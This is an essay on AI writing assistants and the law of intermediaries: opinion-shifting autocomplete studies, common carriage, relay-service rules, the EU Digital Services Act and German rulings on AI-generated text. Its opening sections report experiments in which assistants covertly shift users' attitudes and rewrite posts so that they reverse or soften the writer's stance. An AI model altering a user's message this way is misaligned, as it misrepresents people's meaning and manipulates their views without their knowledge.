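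Dolan (2026) reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, suggestions in favour of standardised testing moved people's attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words shifted as well. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect. Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. They again found a shift towards the assistant's side. Warning people about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift.

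Four of the six researchers had also worked on the 2023 study, so an independent replication would be valuable. Neither study shows how long the change lasts. *Reactive Writers* (2026), another study of an assistant with built-in opinions, proposes that the change occurs because the suggestions draw the writer's attention to a particular framing, which the writer then makes personal by adding their own experiences and tone. The study is not strictly causal, and this explanation is tentative.

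If suggestions do change people's minds, comparing a text with its writer's opinion is no longer a sufficient test of fidelity. The finished message may match the writer's current opinion exactly, partly because the assistant changed that opinion. But in all these studies the researchers biased the assistant on purpose. The results show what a company could do with a feature like Smart Compose, but reveal much less about what such features do now.

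An assistant can influence its users without being designed to. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 Indian and 58 American participants, some of whom received ordinary suggestions from GPT-4o. They wrote in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. With suggestions, the Indians wrote more like the Americans, and described their own food and festivals more as a Western outsider might. The suggestions also saved the Americans more effort. The groups were small, at 24 to 36 people each, but the finding is especially relevant to embedded assistants because someone typing in an email program usually has to accept or ignore the suggestion on the screen, while a chatbot user can ask for a style that suits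 an Indian office.

### Whether users, editors or better models can fix this

Being able to reject an assistant's changes may not be enough to protect a writer's meaning. In Röttger and colleagues' study, writers edited the AI's paragraphs only 23% of the time, usually very lightly, although the researchers had asked them to edit until the text reflected their opinion. When the team repeated the procedure with 669 new writers, those warned that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme edited no more often than those who weren't. A tenant who could lose her home would probably read a draft more carefully than a paid volunteer with a passing view on a political question. But careful reading helps only if she notices the change, and rejecting a suggestion may come too late if seeing it has already influenced her.

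Human editors alter meaning too. A secretary may soften an angry letter, and a newspaper editor may cut the argument that a contributor cared about most. None of these experiments compared AI with professional editors, so they can't show that AI is worse. But editors differ, while a single model may edit messages for millions of people and push many of them the same way. The comparison with editors may justify some alterations, but only by treating the assistant as a kind of editor rather than a neutral conduit.

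Better models may help, though it is harder to judge how much. The newest GPT model that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, reversed about 19% of posts against feminism, compared with 61% for Gemma. Size alone does not seem to explain such differences, since the larger of two Qwen models reversed more of these posts than the smaller one. Companies can also remove some biases by changing a model's instructions. In a separate test of X's "Explain this post" button, which uses Grok, Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the model backed up pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. When they deleted a line telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives where necessary, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

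Instructing the model to be faithful has worked less well. Röttger and colleagues gave their models a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position, but it did not significantly reduce the added extremity. A more elaborate method cut it by more than half. They had the model write several versions, used software they had trained to predict how readers would perceive each one, and chose the version closest to the writer's own position. However, the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph to their own fell from 59% to 49%. The more faithful versions also lost some of the confidence and clarity that the writers had liked. So a company can make its assistant more faithful, but it may have little commercial reason to if its users prefer the less faithful one.

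### Few refusals and many changes

The same experiments show that a model's refusal rate reveals little about its fidelity. When Tsirtsis and colleagues asked for improved tweets, eight of the nine models refused fewer than 2% of the requests. The exception, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused almost 9%. Gemma 3 12B refused only about 1%, but it reversed about 61% of the posts against feminism that it rewrote, compared with about 17% for gpt-oss-20b. The order was different for some other topics, and gpt-oss-20b reversed slightly more of the arguments against gun control than Gemma did.

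An assistant could therefore refuse nothing and still not be neutral. The typewriter argument's second premise, that the assistant works the same way whatever people write, is false of the models in these tests, which treated posts for and against feminism very differently. Regardless of how the law treats companies that modify messages, the maker of such an assistant can't defend a policy of never refusing by saying that it only passes on what people write. The maker could still defend the policy on other grounds, such as the user's right to decide what to say. Unfaithful editing also doesn't give the maker a reason to refuse controversial letters, since the maker could try to make the edits more faithful instead.

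A hidden change can be worse for the user than a refusal to help. A tenant might ask an assistant to help her write to her landlord that she won't pay rent because of the heating. If the assistant declines, she knows she has to write the letter herself. But if it quietly turns her statement into a polite request, she may send the letter and learn what it said only when the landlord ignores it.

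## Common carriage: the duty to serve everyone

A telephone company has to connect a tenant's call to her landlord even if its employees side with the landlord. It is a common carrier, a business legally required to serve everyone on equal terms. If writing assistants had the same duty, their makers could no longer refuse to help with lawful letters they disliked. The duty would not stop an assistant from softening the letters it accepted, though, and liability for a libel in one of them would still depend on separate rules about immunity.

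Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, complains that arguments about common carriage confuse three questions: which businesses are carriers, what rules carriers must follow, and how far the First Amendment, which protects speech from government control in the United States, permits those rules. Answering one question does not settle the others. A state could declare every writing assistant a common carrier but require only that all customers pay the same price, which would leave the assistants free to refuse requests. If the state instead banned refusals, a court could strike the law down. Reid doubts that there is a single body of common carriage law, since the rules for telegraphs, cable television and internet access came from different statutes written for different problems.

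### Who counts as a carrier

The oldest test is whether a business holds itself out as willing to serve everyone. According to the court ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026), the first reported case involved a ferryman in 1348, and by the seventeenth century the duty also covered innkeepers and farriers. Ray explains in *Off the Rails* that courts justified the duty by the weak position of travellers and people shipping goods. A ferryman, for example, knows that someone who reaches the river at dusk can't easily look for another ferry.

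The test has a loophole. A ferryman who turns some passengers away is arguably not offering to serve everyone, so he is not a common carrier and has no duty to take them. Reid describes the same problem in the dispute over net neutrality, the rules that stopped American internet providers from blocking or favouring particular websites. One judge reasoned that the rules did not apply to a provider that openly sold a filtered service. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the same court, objected that this reduced them to a "simple prohibition against false advertising". In the test's defence, Reid points out that no internet provider had publicly shown any interest in selling filtered access, which would probably have angered its customers.

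Judges also disagree about whether a business with published rules serves everyone. Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, thought that social media platforms do, because they offer everyone the same terms. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed because those terms forbid some content, so the platforms decide message by message what to publish. An assistant whose maker applied one content policy to all its users would count as serving everyone under Oldham's test but not under the Eleventh Circuit's.

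Another test is market power. If only one company can connect a call, a customer it turns away has nowhere else to go. This is a good reason to impose a duty to serve, but market power is a poor guide to which businesses have had one. Reid notes that the law has often treated transport firms with many competitors as common carriers, while leaving out dominant firms in businesses such as eyeglasses and sweets.

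The loosest test is public importance. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1876), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the price of storing grain in Chicago because the warehouses were "affected with a public interest". Almost any business could meet that description. Ray would limit this test to companies that have accepted special privileges from the state, such as a legal monopoly or the power to take private land, and that owe the public equal service in return. He would keep the holding-out test for carriers of people and goods and drop the market-power test. Yoo, in *What's In a Name?*, accepts only the holding-out test.

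### Telegraphs, telephones and unlawful messages

On Ray's account, telegraph companies had to serve everyone because they had used the state's power over land to build their lines. When they garbled messages, the courts had to decide whether they also owed the strict duty of care that applied to carriers of other people's property. The Supreme Court eventually ruled that they did not. So nineteenth-century law already separated the duty to serve from the duty not to alter, since a telegraph company had to accept everyone's telegrams but was not held to a parcel carrier's standard for delivering them intact.

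Congress brought the telegraph and telephone under federal regulation with the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 and the Communications Act of 1934. The federal definition of telecommunications, which Yoo quotes, now covers transmitting information the user chooses "without change in the form or content". This definition fits a telephone line much better than a rewrite button, which changes the user's words.

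The duty to serve everyone has never quite required carriers to accept all content. The telephone company's duty in the case of the libelled bishop covered only legal uses, and telephone companies have sometimes been able to refuse lawful material as well. In *Carlin Communications v. Mountain States Telephone* (1987), a federal appeals court held that Mountain States could keep sexually explicit recordings off its paid message service in Arizona, provided the state had not forced it to. Ordinary private calls are different because the company does not choose what callers talk about.

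An assistant with a carrier's duties could still decline to write a fraudulent invoice. The duty would matter for lawful requests that a cautious company might refuse, such as a scathing but truthful complaint, a crude joke for a friend's birthday or a leaflet for an unpopular cause.

### Email and search in the courts

Email has taken over much of what the post and the telegraph used to do, so it is the obvious place to look for a modern version of the duty. Texas has gone furthest in applying it to email. *Impeding Electronic Mail Messages Prohibited* (2021), a section of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, bars email providers from intentionally impeding another person's message because of its content. Providers may still block a message if another law authorises it, or if they reasonably and in good faith believe that it contains malicious code, obscene material, depictions of sexual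 conduct or anything else unlawful. A separate Texas provision protects companies for blocking commercial email that breaks the state's rules.

The email rule took effect on 2 December 2021 as part of HB20, a law better known for restricting how large social media platforms moderate posts. Technology trade groups challenged the law, but The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that their case concerned only two sections, and the email rule was not one of them. In August 2025 one of the groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was still arguing in a Texas federal court that HB20 is unconstitutional on its face. In its brief that month, the association noted that the social media provisions exclude email. The email rule was still in the state's code in 2025, and no court seems to have applied it.

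A common carriage rule would probably not apply to most refusals by a writing assistant. If Gmail's "Help me write" declines to draft a letter, there is no message yet for Google to impede. The rule might well apply, however, if an assistant refused to send an email that the user had already written and confirmed.

The Republican National Committee tried to get a similar result under a much older California law. TechFreedom (2025), a policy group that supported Google, quotes the 1872 statute, which treats anyone who offers to carry "persons, property, or messages" for the public as a common carrier, with an exception for telegraphic messages. The committee alleged that Gmail had treated its messages as spam for part of every month between February and September 2022. Its complaint cited a university study that found Gmail marked about 68% of Republican campaign emails as spam and 8% of Democratic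 ones, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*. Google replied that it applies the same algorithm to everyone's mail.

An uneven result doesn't prove political bias. After the Federal Trade Commission's chairman raised a similar complaint in 2025, specialists who track spam attributed the difference to the main Republican fundraising platform, which they said sends its messages in ways that look more like spam (Krebs on Security, *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work*, 2025). The suit also showed how hard it is to define a carrier's duty for email. The committee's lawyer conceded at the hearing that a carrier can always filter dangerous or harmful material. Judge Michelle Friedland replied that spam is "kind of in the eye of the beholder", Courthouse News reported.

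On 16 January 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal of *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* in a ruling that does not bind later courts. They called the relationship between an email sender and Google an "imperfect fit" for the law of carriers and passengers, but they decided the case on the narrower ground that spam filtering is a service for Gmail's users, and the committee had not claimed to be one. A Gmail user whose own request for a draft failed would not have that problem, though she would still have to persuade a court that drafting counts as common carriage.

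The Ohio case makes that look difficult. In 2021 the state's attorney general, Dave Yost, sued to have Google's search engine declared a common carrier. The trial court let the suit go ahead in 2022 but dismissed it in August 2025. The state appealed with the support of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, but the appeals court ruled for Google on 8 June 2026.

Judge Andrew King was willing to assume that Google might have some duty to fairly transmit a user's query, which is in the user's own words. But Google creates the page of results, and traditional carriers, King wrote, "do not create the cargo they transport". He also found that the usual remedy, in which courts ask whether a carrier's price is fair, made no sense for search because Google charges searchers nothing. A duty of equal treatment would instead have to govern the content of the results, which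 raises free-speech problems.

The reasoning about cargo applies almost word for word to drafting, because a user sends in a request and the software returns a letter that did not exist before. The reasoning about price applies less well, because many people pay for assistants by subscription. King's court also remarked that Gmail appears to work more like a common carrier than search does, though it did not have to decide the point.

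Yost has since left office. In *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)*, a scornful account of the suit, Goldman (2026) guesses that Yost's successors will not spend more on it.

### People who work as conduits

American law imposes both parts of the neutral-conduit ideal, serving everyone and altering nothing, on one group of people who handle other people's words, the workers in the telecommunications relay service. The service lets deaf and speech-impaired people use the telephone. In its original form, the caller types, and an operator called a communications assistant reads the words aloud to the person at the other end and types back the reply. In video relay, the caller signs to an interpreter on a screen.

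The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires telephone relay services for people with hearing or speech disabilities to be "functionally equivalent" to an ordinary telephone call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, set out what that means for operators in *Misuse of Internet Protocol (IP) Relay Service And Video Relay Service* (2006). Operators may not refuse calls or intentionally alter a conversation, and must relay it word for word. They generally may not disclose what they hear or keep records of it. The rules are meant to let relay users have any conversation they want in confidence, as other callers do, even though a third person is on the line. An FCC guide compares reaching an operator to getting a dial tone.

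A telephone relay operator understands every word of a deaf caller's cruel break-up message and reads it out anyway, because deaf people have as much right to be cruel on the telephone as anyone else. This is a serious objection to the view that an intermediary must take responsibility for a message once it can understand it. A writing assistant's ability to process meaning is therefore not enough, by itself, to show that it should refuse to help.

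Operators' duty to relay calls verbatim has exceptions. In the 2018 text of the Code of Federal Regulations, the duty applies only so far as it is consistent with laws against using telephone facilities "for illegal purposes". Users can ask for a summary instead, or for interpretation of a call in American Sign Language, which has its own grammar and cannot be read out word by word. If a user's speech is hard to understand, an operator may help with the call, provided the user stays in control and does not object.

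The conduit ideal is especially hard to apply to interpreting. Video interpreters must be able to interpret "effectively, accurately, and impartially", according to the rules quoted by the National Association of the Deaf (2020). The traditional view of interpreters' ethics is that an interpreter adds nothing, omits nothing and takes no side. Critics reply that nobody can work that way. Melanie Metzger's *Sign Language Interpreting: Deconstructing the Myth of Neutrality* (1999) argued from recorded conversations that interpreters inevitably influence the exchange, for example by explaining who is speaking or asking someone to repeat a remark. An interpreter must also choose among English words that differ in force. The critics are right that no interpreter can be a perfect conduit, but an interpreter can still aim to convey what the signer means, and an employer can still dismiss one who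 tones down complaints. That kind of standard would suit a rewrite button better than a rule of literal accuracy, which no rewrite could satisfy.

The relay service also shows how a duty never to refuse can enable abuse. Operators on the older system could see the caller's telephone number, but in 2002 the FCC approved an internet version that gave them no identifying information. Techdirt's *IP Relay Abuse Out Of Hand* (2004) described hearing people making free calls, children getting operators to read out whatever they typed, and Nigerian scammers. In the typical fraud, someone abroad typed an order for goods that were easy to resell, which the operator had to read out to an American shop, then paid with a stolen card and had the goods shipped overseas.

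Relay staff often knew when a call was fraudulent. The FCC listed the signs: a caller who offered several card numbers, gave first and last names in the wrong order, never haggled and asked little about the product. Shopkeepers became wary of relay calls, although refusing them could break disability law. The fraud therefore hurt both the shops and the deaf customers the rule was meant to protect.

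In 2006 the FCC asked whether internet relay operators should be allowed to block or end suspicious calls, or warn the shopkeeper receiving them. It worried that this would take operators out of their role as "invisible conduits". Many people had no good substitute for internet relay. The National Association of the Deaf knew of people in car accidents who could reach the emergency services only through it.

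The FCC then focused on who was calling. In 2008 it required users to register and told providers to verify their names and addresses, for example by posting a card to the address or checking identity on camera. New users could still make calls while they waited for verification, and fraudsters exploited this for long periods. In 2012 the FCC restricted unverified users to emergency calls (Federal Register, 2012). Consumer groups accepted the change but wanted providers to finish each check within 72 hours, and the FCC declined to set a deadline. By then it had also introduced audits, record-keeping duties and certification rules. None of these measures let operators end a call because of what the caller said.

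A company could copy this approach by checking its users more carefully and their letters less. Gmail users have accounts, but an account that anyone can open under a false name is not much better than the relay's guest access. Identity checks also would not stop a verified user from threatening a former partner. The relay's fraudsters had to write their own scripts, while a writing assistant bound by the same rule would improve a script, translate it and produce a thousand variations. The harm from never refusing could therefore be much greater.

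The reason for the operators' duty also applies less strongly to most users of writing assistants. Without the relay, a deaf caller might have no way to telephone a shop, whereas the tenant whose assistant refuses to help her can still write to her landlord herself. Some disabled writers depend on these tools, and for them the comparison with the relay is much closer.

### The tests at each level of assistance

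Carriage means taking something from one place to another. When a writing assistant corrects, suggests, rewrites or drafts text, it returns the text to the writer, usually in the same window, so none of these tasks looks much like carriage.

Of the things a writing assistant does, correcting spelling is closest in spirit to common carriage. The user supplies the whole message, and a spelling checker that changes "recieve" to "receive" adds almost nothing to it. Correction does change the form of the text, which the federal definition of telecommunications rules out. But the allowance for relay users with speech disabilities shows that a carrier can give some help and still have a carrier's duties, if the user remains in charge. A rule that a spelling checker must correct misspellings of every word in its dictionary, including "abortion", would be easy to state and follow.

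The duty to serve everyone fits suggestions poorly for a different reason. It applies when somebody asks for service, and Smart Compose makes its suggestions unasked. Requiring Google to offer "him" and "her" equally often would regulate what the company volunteers, which is closer to telling an innkeeper what to recommend for dinner than to making him rent out a room.

A rewrite mixes the user's content with the company's. When the woman with the unfinished kitchen asks for a more professional complaint, she supplies the facts, but much of the wording comes from the software. A sensible test, drawn from the relay rules, is whether she keeps control of the message. A preview and an undo button give her formal control, but she may have little in practice, since participants in Röttger and colleagues' experiment edited fewer than a quarter of the paragraphs that AI wrote for them.

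Drafting fails the carrier tests most clearly, because the software writes nearly all of the message. Federal rules currently define a communications assistant as a person who "transliterates or interprets" a conversation between other people. A communications assistant who invented a caller's reasons for returning a sofa would be breaking the rules, but a drafting tool is meant to invent wording and sometimes reasons.

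Sending, by contrast, could well count as carriage. Delivering an email the user has confirmed is much like delivering a telegram, and the courts' doubts about Gmail concerned filtering and whether the law fits email senders more than delivery itself. If Google Docs drafts and sends an email on one instruction, a carrier's duty could sensibly apply only to the sending. Google could then decline to write a message, but it would have to send a lawful one that the user had written herself.

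The other tests add little to the case for treating writing assistants as common carriers. Gmail's size gives Google great influence, but a user who dislikes its assistant can type the email herself or paste it in from another program, so she has alternatives that a traveller at the only ferry lacks. Writing assistants also don't seem to depend on the kind of state privilege that Ray has in mind, such as the power to take land. Email is important to the public, but so are many goods that aren't subject to common carriage, such as shoes.

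A legislature could still impose a similar duty by statute even if writing assistants fail these tests. It would have to define that duty, because the word "carrier" does not. The statute might forbid refusals based on a user's political views, require an explanation for every refusal, or require help with every lawful request. The last requirement would be far more intrusive than the others, because it would dictate what the company's software must write.

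### Whether a state could make a model write

Proposals to treat language models as carriers are beginning to appear, though some would do little for the tenant. In a July 2026 blog post, vrypan compares the leading models to the telephone network and argues that customers who pay for a model's output should be free to use it for any lawful purpose. The main example is distillation, training a new model on the output of an existing one. The proposal is mostly about what customers do with text after they receive it, so a company could accept it entirely and still refuse to draft the tenant's letter.

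Bloomberg Law's *Ohio's Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026) reports that at an April 2026 hearing in Ohio's case, King observed that ChatGPT and Gemini also answer users' queries. He wondered whether a win for the state would open their makers to regulation too. Goldman jokes that a second round of lawsuits may demand common-carrier treatment for AI output.

The basic objection is that telephone networks transmit content, whereas models produce it. Lawrence makes this point in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* but still finds useful lessons in telephone history. AT&T once barred customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines. After regulators and courts weakened the ban, most prominently in the FCC's *Carterfone* decision of 1968, new firms brought in answering machines, fax machines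 and modems. Lawrence, who was then policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, suggests that standard interfaces might do something similar for AI applications. For writing tools, this would mean letting people plug an assistant of their choice into Gmail or Word. One company's refusals would then matter less, and no government would have to dictate what any company's model writes.

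A law imposing this duty would face a First Amendment challenge, and calling the company a common carrier would probably not save the law. Yoo quotes the Eleventh Circuit's view that a state cannot strip a business of its speech rights "merely by labeling it a common carrier". Justice Clarence Thomas, now the Supreme Court's leading advocate of treating platforms as carriers, wrote in 1996 that such a label had no real First Amendment consequences for cable television. Ray thinks the matter is less settled, because courts might hold that a true carrier's duty to serve overrides its speech rights, or even that the First Amendment restrains carriers as it restrains the government. But Ray also argues that a legislature cannot create such a result simply by redefining "common carrier".

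*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned the Texas social media law and a similar one from Florida. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not analysed the laws' full reach. The majority also explained that the First Amendment protects businesses that compile and curate other people's speech from having to include messages they would rather exclude. The majority did not discuss common carriers, but it suggested that transmitting direct messages might involve less editorial choice than curating a feed, which would help a state that wanted to regulate only sending.

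*303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) involved work closer to drafting. The Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its law against discrimination by businesses to make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Like a writing assistant, the designer would have produced new material for a paying customer. If a state cannot compel her to compose a message she objects to, a software company has a strong argument that the state cannot compel it either.

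Google's situation differs from the designer's in ways that might matter. She would have made each website herself, whereas nobody at Google composes the letters that Gemini drafts, and Google tells users not to attribute them to the company. It would be a little odd for Google to disclaim a letter as its own speech and then object that being required to write it violates the company's freedom of speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in a separate opinion in *Moody*, asking whether a platform that lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful has made the kind of human choice that the First Amendment protects.

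The constitutional doubt about a duty to serve everyone seems stronger for some refusals than for others. If a company decides that its assistant will not write discriminatory material, people have made a choice about content, and a law overriding that choice would look much like the one in *303 Creative*. No one makes such a choice when a filter misreads a phrase and blocks a message about a medical appointment. A state might have more room to require the company to correct such mistakes, or to run its spelling checker on every lawful letter, since correcting "recieve" expresses no opinion. Under current decisions, a state that tried to make a company's model compose any lawful text a user requests would probably lose, but no court has yet ruled on such a law.

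A company could also take on the duty voluntarily, by advertising an assistant that helps with any lawful letter. If it then refused to help with one, the user could complain that the company had broken its promise. Kavanaugh meant his remark about false advertising as a criticism of net neutrality, but that modest rule has an advantage for writing tools, because the state would hold the company to its own description of its product without deciding what the product should write.

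## Mere-conduit and neutral-tool rules: when an intermediary is liable

Suppose the tenant emails her landlord and falsely accuses him of forging the gas safety certificate. Several companies carry the message, including her internet provider and the email services at both ends. If they were all liable for the libel, they would each have to read their customers' mail or stop carrying anything that looked risky. European and American law therefore spare companies liability for many of the messages they carry, and leave it with the person who wrote them.

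Bassini and Palumbo explain in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) that intermediaries got special treatment because, unlike publishers, they have no editorial control. In return for staying out of the content, a company avoids liability for it. EU and US law differ on how far a company can involve itself before it loses this protection, which matters a great deal for writing assistants because their purpose is to change what people write.

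### The conditions of Article 4

The European rule is in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries. Article 4, headed "Mere conduit", applies to a service that transmits information provided by its user or gives access to a network. Hannes Snellman's *Liability of providers of intermediary services*, a law firm's copy of the rules with their official explanatory recitals, lists three conditions for avoiding liability. The provider must not initiate the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information.

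Most of what a writing assistant does falls outside Article 4, whether or not it meets the article's conditions, because, as with common carriage, only sending takes a message from one person to another. The conditions still help show which kinds of assistance resemble a conduit's work.

| Assistance | Starts the transmission? | Chooses the recipient? | Chooses or changes the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
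| Correcting | No | No | Yes, slightly |
| Suggesting | No | No | Yes, if the user accepts |
| Rewriting | No | No | Yes |
| Drafting | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Sending an email the user has confirmed | No, the user does | No, the user approves the list | No |
| Answering invitations on a standing instruction | Arguably | No, the reply goes to the organiser | Yes, it accepts or declines |

Nearly all the difficulty comes from the condition about content. Recital 21 allows "manipulations of a technical nature" during transmission if they preserve the integrity of the information. Splitting an email into packets and reassembling it at the other end would presumably qualify. Correcting "recieve" to "receive" is harmless, but it changes the text and is not a by-product of transmitting it. Rewriting a refusal to pay rent as a hope for a speedy resolution is much further from a technical manipulation.

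The email service around the assistant can still qualify as a mere conduit. Suppose the tenant runs Gmail's Proofread on her letter, reads the result and presses Send. Proofread has modified her text, but Gmail then delivers exactly the letter she approved. Recital 28 lists web-based email among the services that can benefit from the exemptions, so Google can be a mere conduit when it delivers the letter, even though it was not one when it edited the letter. The distinction would be clearer if she had edited the letter in Word and pasted it into Gmail, because different companies would then have handled the editing and the delivery.

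The case is harder if "Help me write" invented the accusation about the certificate and the tenant sent it without noticing. Article 4 protects the transmission of information that the user provides, but under recital 18 the exemptions do not cover information that comes from the provider itself. Google could argue that the tenant made the words hers by sending them. The landlord could reply that he is suing over the writing, not the delivery, and Article 4 would be a weak defence to that claim. If he reads his mail in Outlook, Microsoft would still be protected for delivering the same sentence because it did not help write it.

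Losing the exemption does not make a company liable. Under Recital 17, the DSA only establishes when a provider *cannot* be liable, and other EU or national law determines when it is. A spelling checker does not qualify for the Article 4 exemption, but a landlord who sued its maker for correcting a tenant's libel would still need a law that makes such corrections wrongful. The lost exemption therefore probably matters little when the software only corrects text, but it could matter much more when the software supplies the accusation.

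### Hosting and the "active role"

Article 6 has a separate exemption for companies that store their users' material. If the tenant keeps her letter in Google Docs, Google is not liable for it as long as it does not know that the content is illegal and acts quickly to remove or block it after finding out. This is stricter than the rule the New York judges applied to the telephone company, which did not have to act to avoid liability even after its managers had listened to the accusations against the bishop.

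A host also loses its protection if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it. That phrase in recital 18 comes from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Google France* (2010), the Court considered whether Google was a neutral host for adverts when the advertisers had bought other companies' trademarks as search keywords. It held that charging for the service and setting its terms did not make Google's role active, but that Google's part in drafting the advertiser's message would be relevant. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court held that eBay could not rely on the exemption for offers it had helped sellers with, for example by "optimising the presentation" of them.

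A button marked "Professional" optimises the presentation of a letter, and "Help me write" drafts the message, so both may give the provider an active role. But the Court held in a 2021 case about YouTube that automatically indexing and recommending videos does not by itself give a platform knowledge of what is illegal in them. Google could argue the same about a model that rewrites millions of letters that no employee reads. That argument seems good against a claim that Google has knowledge of the content, but weaker against a claim that it has control, because Google trains and instructs the model that picks the words. A light rewrite might pass the active-role test, but a full draft probably would not. A more basic problem with a full draft is that the user did not provide most of the information in it.

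### Whether a model that writes is an intermediary at all

All these exemptions apply only to intermediaries, which stand between the people who provide information and the people who receive it. Bassini and Palumbo point out that the user of a generative AI service provides only the prompt, while the service produces the answer. If producing the answer counts as creating content, the company behind the service is a content provider and the exemptions do not apply to it.

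On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a status that starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra duties, such as assessing the risks its service poses to minors and elections. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because people often chat with it without searching the web. It is still unclear whether the Commission will designate the chat function in its own right.

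The Commission's decision to label ChatGPT a search engine rather than a platform, like a social network, had consequences for liability. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that the platform label would have implied that a model's output is third-party material which OpenAI merely hosts, which would have shielded the company from liability. The search label avoids that implication, but the DSA's strictest rules, which should now apply when someone asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, may not apply when they talk with it about how to vote.

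A tool that drafts emails looks even less like a search engine than the chat function does. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that a search engine under the DSA must let people search more or less the whole web. Someone who asks for a politer letter to their builder is not searching for anything. The Commission might also treat an embedded assistant as part of the product that contains it. According to a Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been integrated into a social network, as Grok is. But private email does not publish anything to the public, so Gmail's assistant could not become part of a platform this way.

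Scholars disagree about how far the existing categories cover generative AI. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) classifies ChatGPT as a hybrid host, partly because it stores its users' prompts and custom versions of the chatbot. That classification fits the prompts, which users provide, but it does not obviously make the replies user-provided information, just as keeping a client's letter on file does not make a law firm's answer the client's work. *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI* (Ershad Tavanadoost, 2026), a thesis published by Stanford and Vienna, concludes that no existing category is adequate and proposes a new one, "Enhanced Generative Intermediaries".

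Bassini and Palumbo concede that the DSA fits generative AI badly, but would apply it anyway as a "stick-and-carrot" deal. Companies would accept duties to assess and reduce risks, and in exchange would be liable for illegal output only as hosts are, which in practice means after someone has notified them. They think strict liability for text produced by a black box would be harsh. Someone defamed by the first version of a draft might reply that the company chose to sell the black box. Their deal is also a proposal for what the law should do. The more natural reading of the current DSA is that a letter composed by a model is not information provided by the user, however short or detailed the prompt was.

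### What German courts have decided

National courts have had to rule on AI text before it is settled which liability category it belongs to. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich granted a publishing house an injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. For searches that included the word "scam", the summaries had said the publisher and its subsidiary were known for dubious business practices and linked them to subscription traps. The information concerned unrelated companies, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*.

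German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to other people's wrongs, liable only after it learns of an obvious violation. Google claimed the same treatment for a summary its system had generated. The court refused, mainly because the summary made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The summary was also in Google's own words and had a structure found in none of the sources. The court held Google responsible for the result because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its output. The fact that readers could have checked the links did not change the court's decision.

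The Munich court distinguished an earlier ruling on Google's autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish a search and is much closer to Smart Compose. In that 2013 ruling, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for harmful suggestions only if it failed to act reasonably once it knew about them. The Munich judges thought AI Overviews went far beyond displaying word combinations drawn from other users' searches. Next-word suggestions in an email fall somewhere between autocomplete and AI Overviews. They are short and the user can ignore them, as with autocomplete, but a model generates them, and they finish the writer's statement instead of a query.

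The ruling is provisional, and Google, which views the case as concerning narrow errors, said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). But other German courts have been moving in the same direction. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) lists a Hamburg decision on a chatbot's fabrication and decisions from Frankfurt and Hamm based on competition law. The Hamm decision may go to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno expects these rulings to end the habit of treating an algorithm as a "neutral conduit".

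That goes too far for rewriting. AI Overviews present a company's summary to members of the public who did not help write it. When the woman with the unfinished kitchen clicks "Professional", the claims about the builder are hers, and she reads the new version before anyone else does. The Munich court's reasoning would apply to her letter only where the software had added something, such as a claim that the builder had cheated other customers. The reasoning fits better when the software drafts a letter from a single line, because most of the statements then come from the model. Even then, a later court would have to consider that the user chose to send the letter.

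### A line between editing and writing

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act comes close to separating an assistant's minor edits from its more substantial work, although it concerns labelling, not liability. It requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificially generated or manipulated, in a machine-readable format. The duty does not apply "to the extent" that a system performs an assistive function for standard editing or does not substantially alter the input or its meaning.

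The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted that summer, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The Commission has sponsored a voluntary code of practice on marking content, first published in draft in December 2025, and set out to explain the exceptions in separate guidelines.

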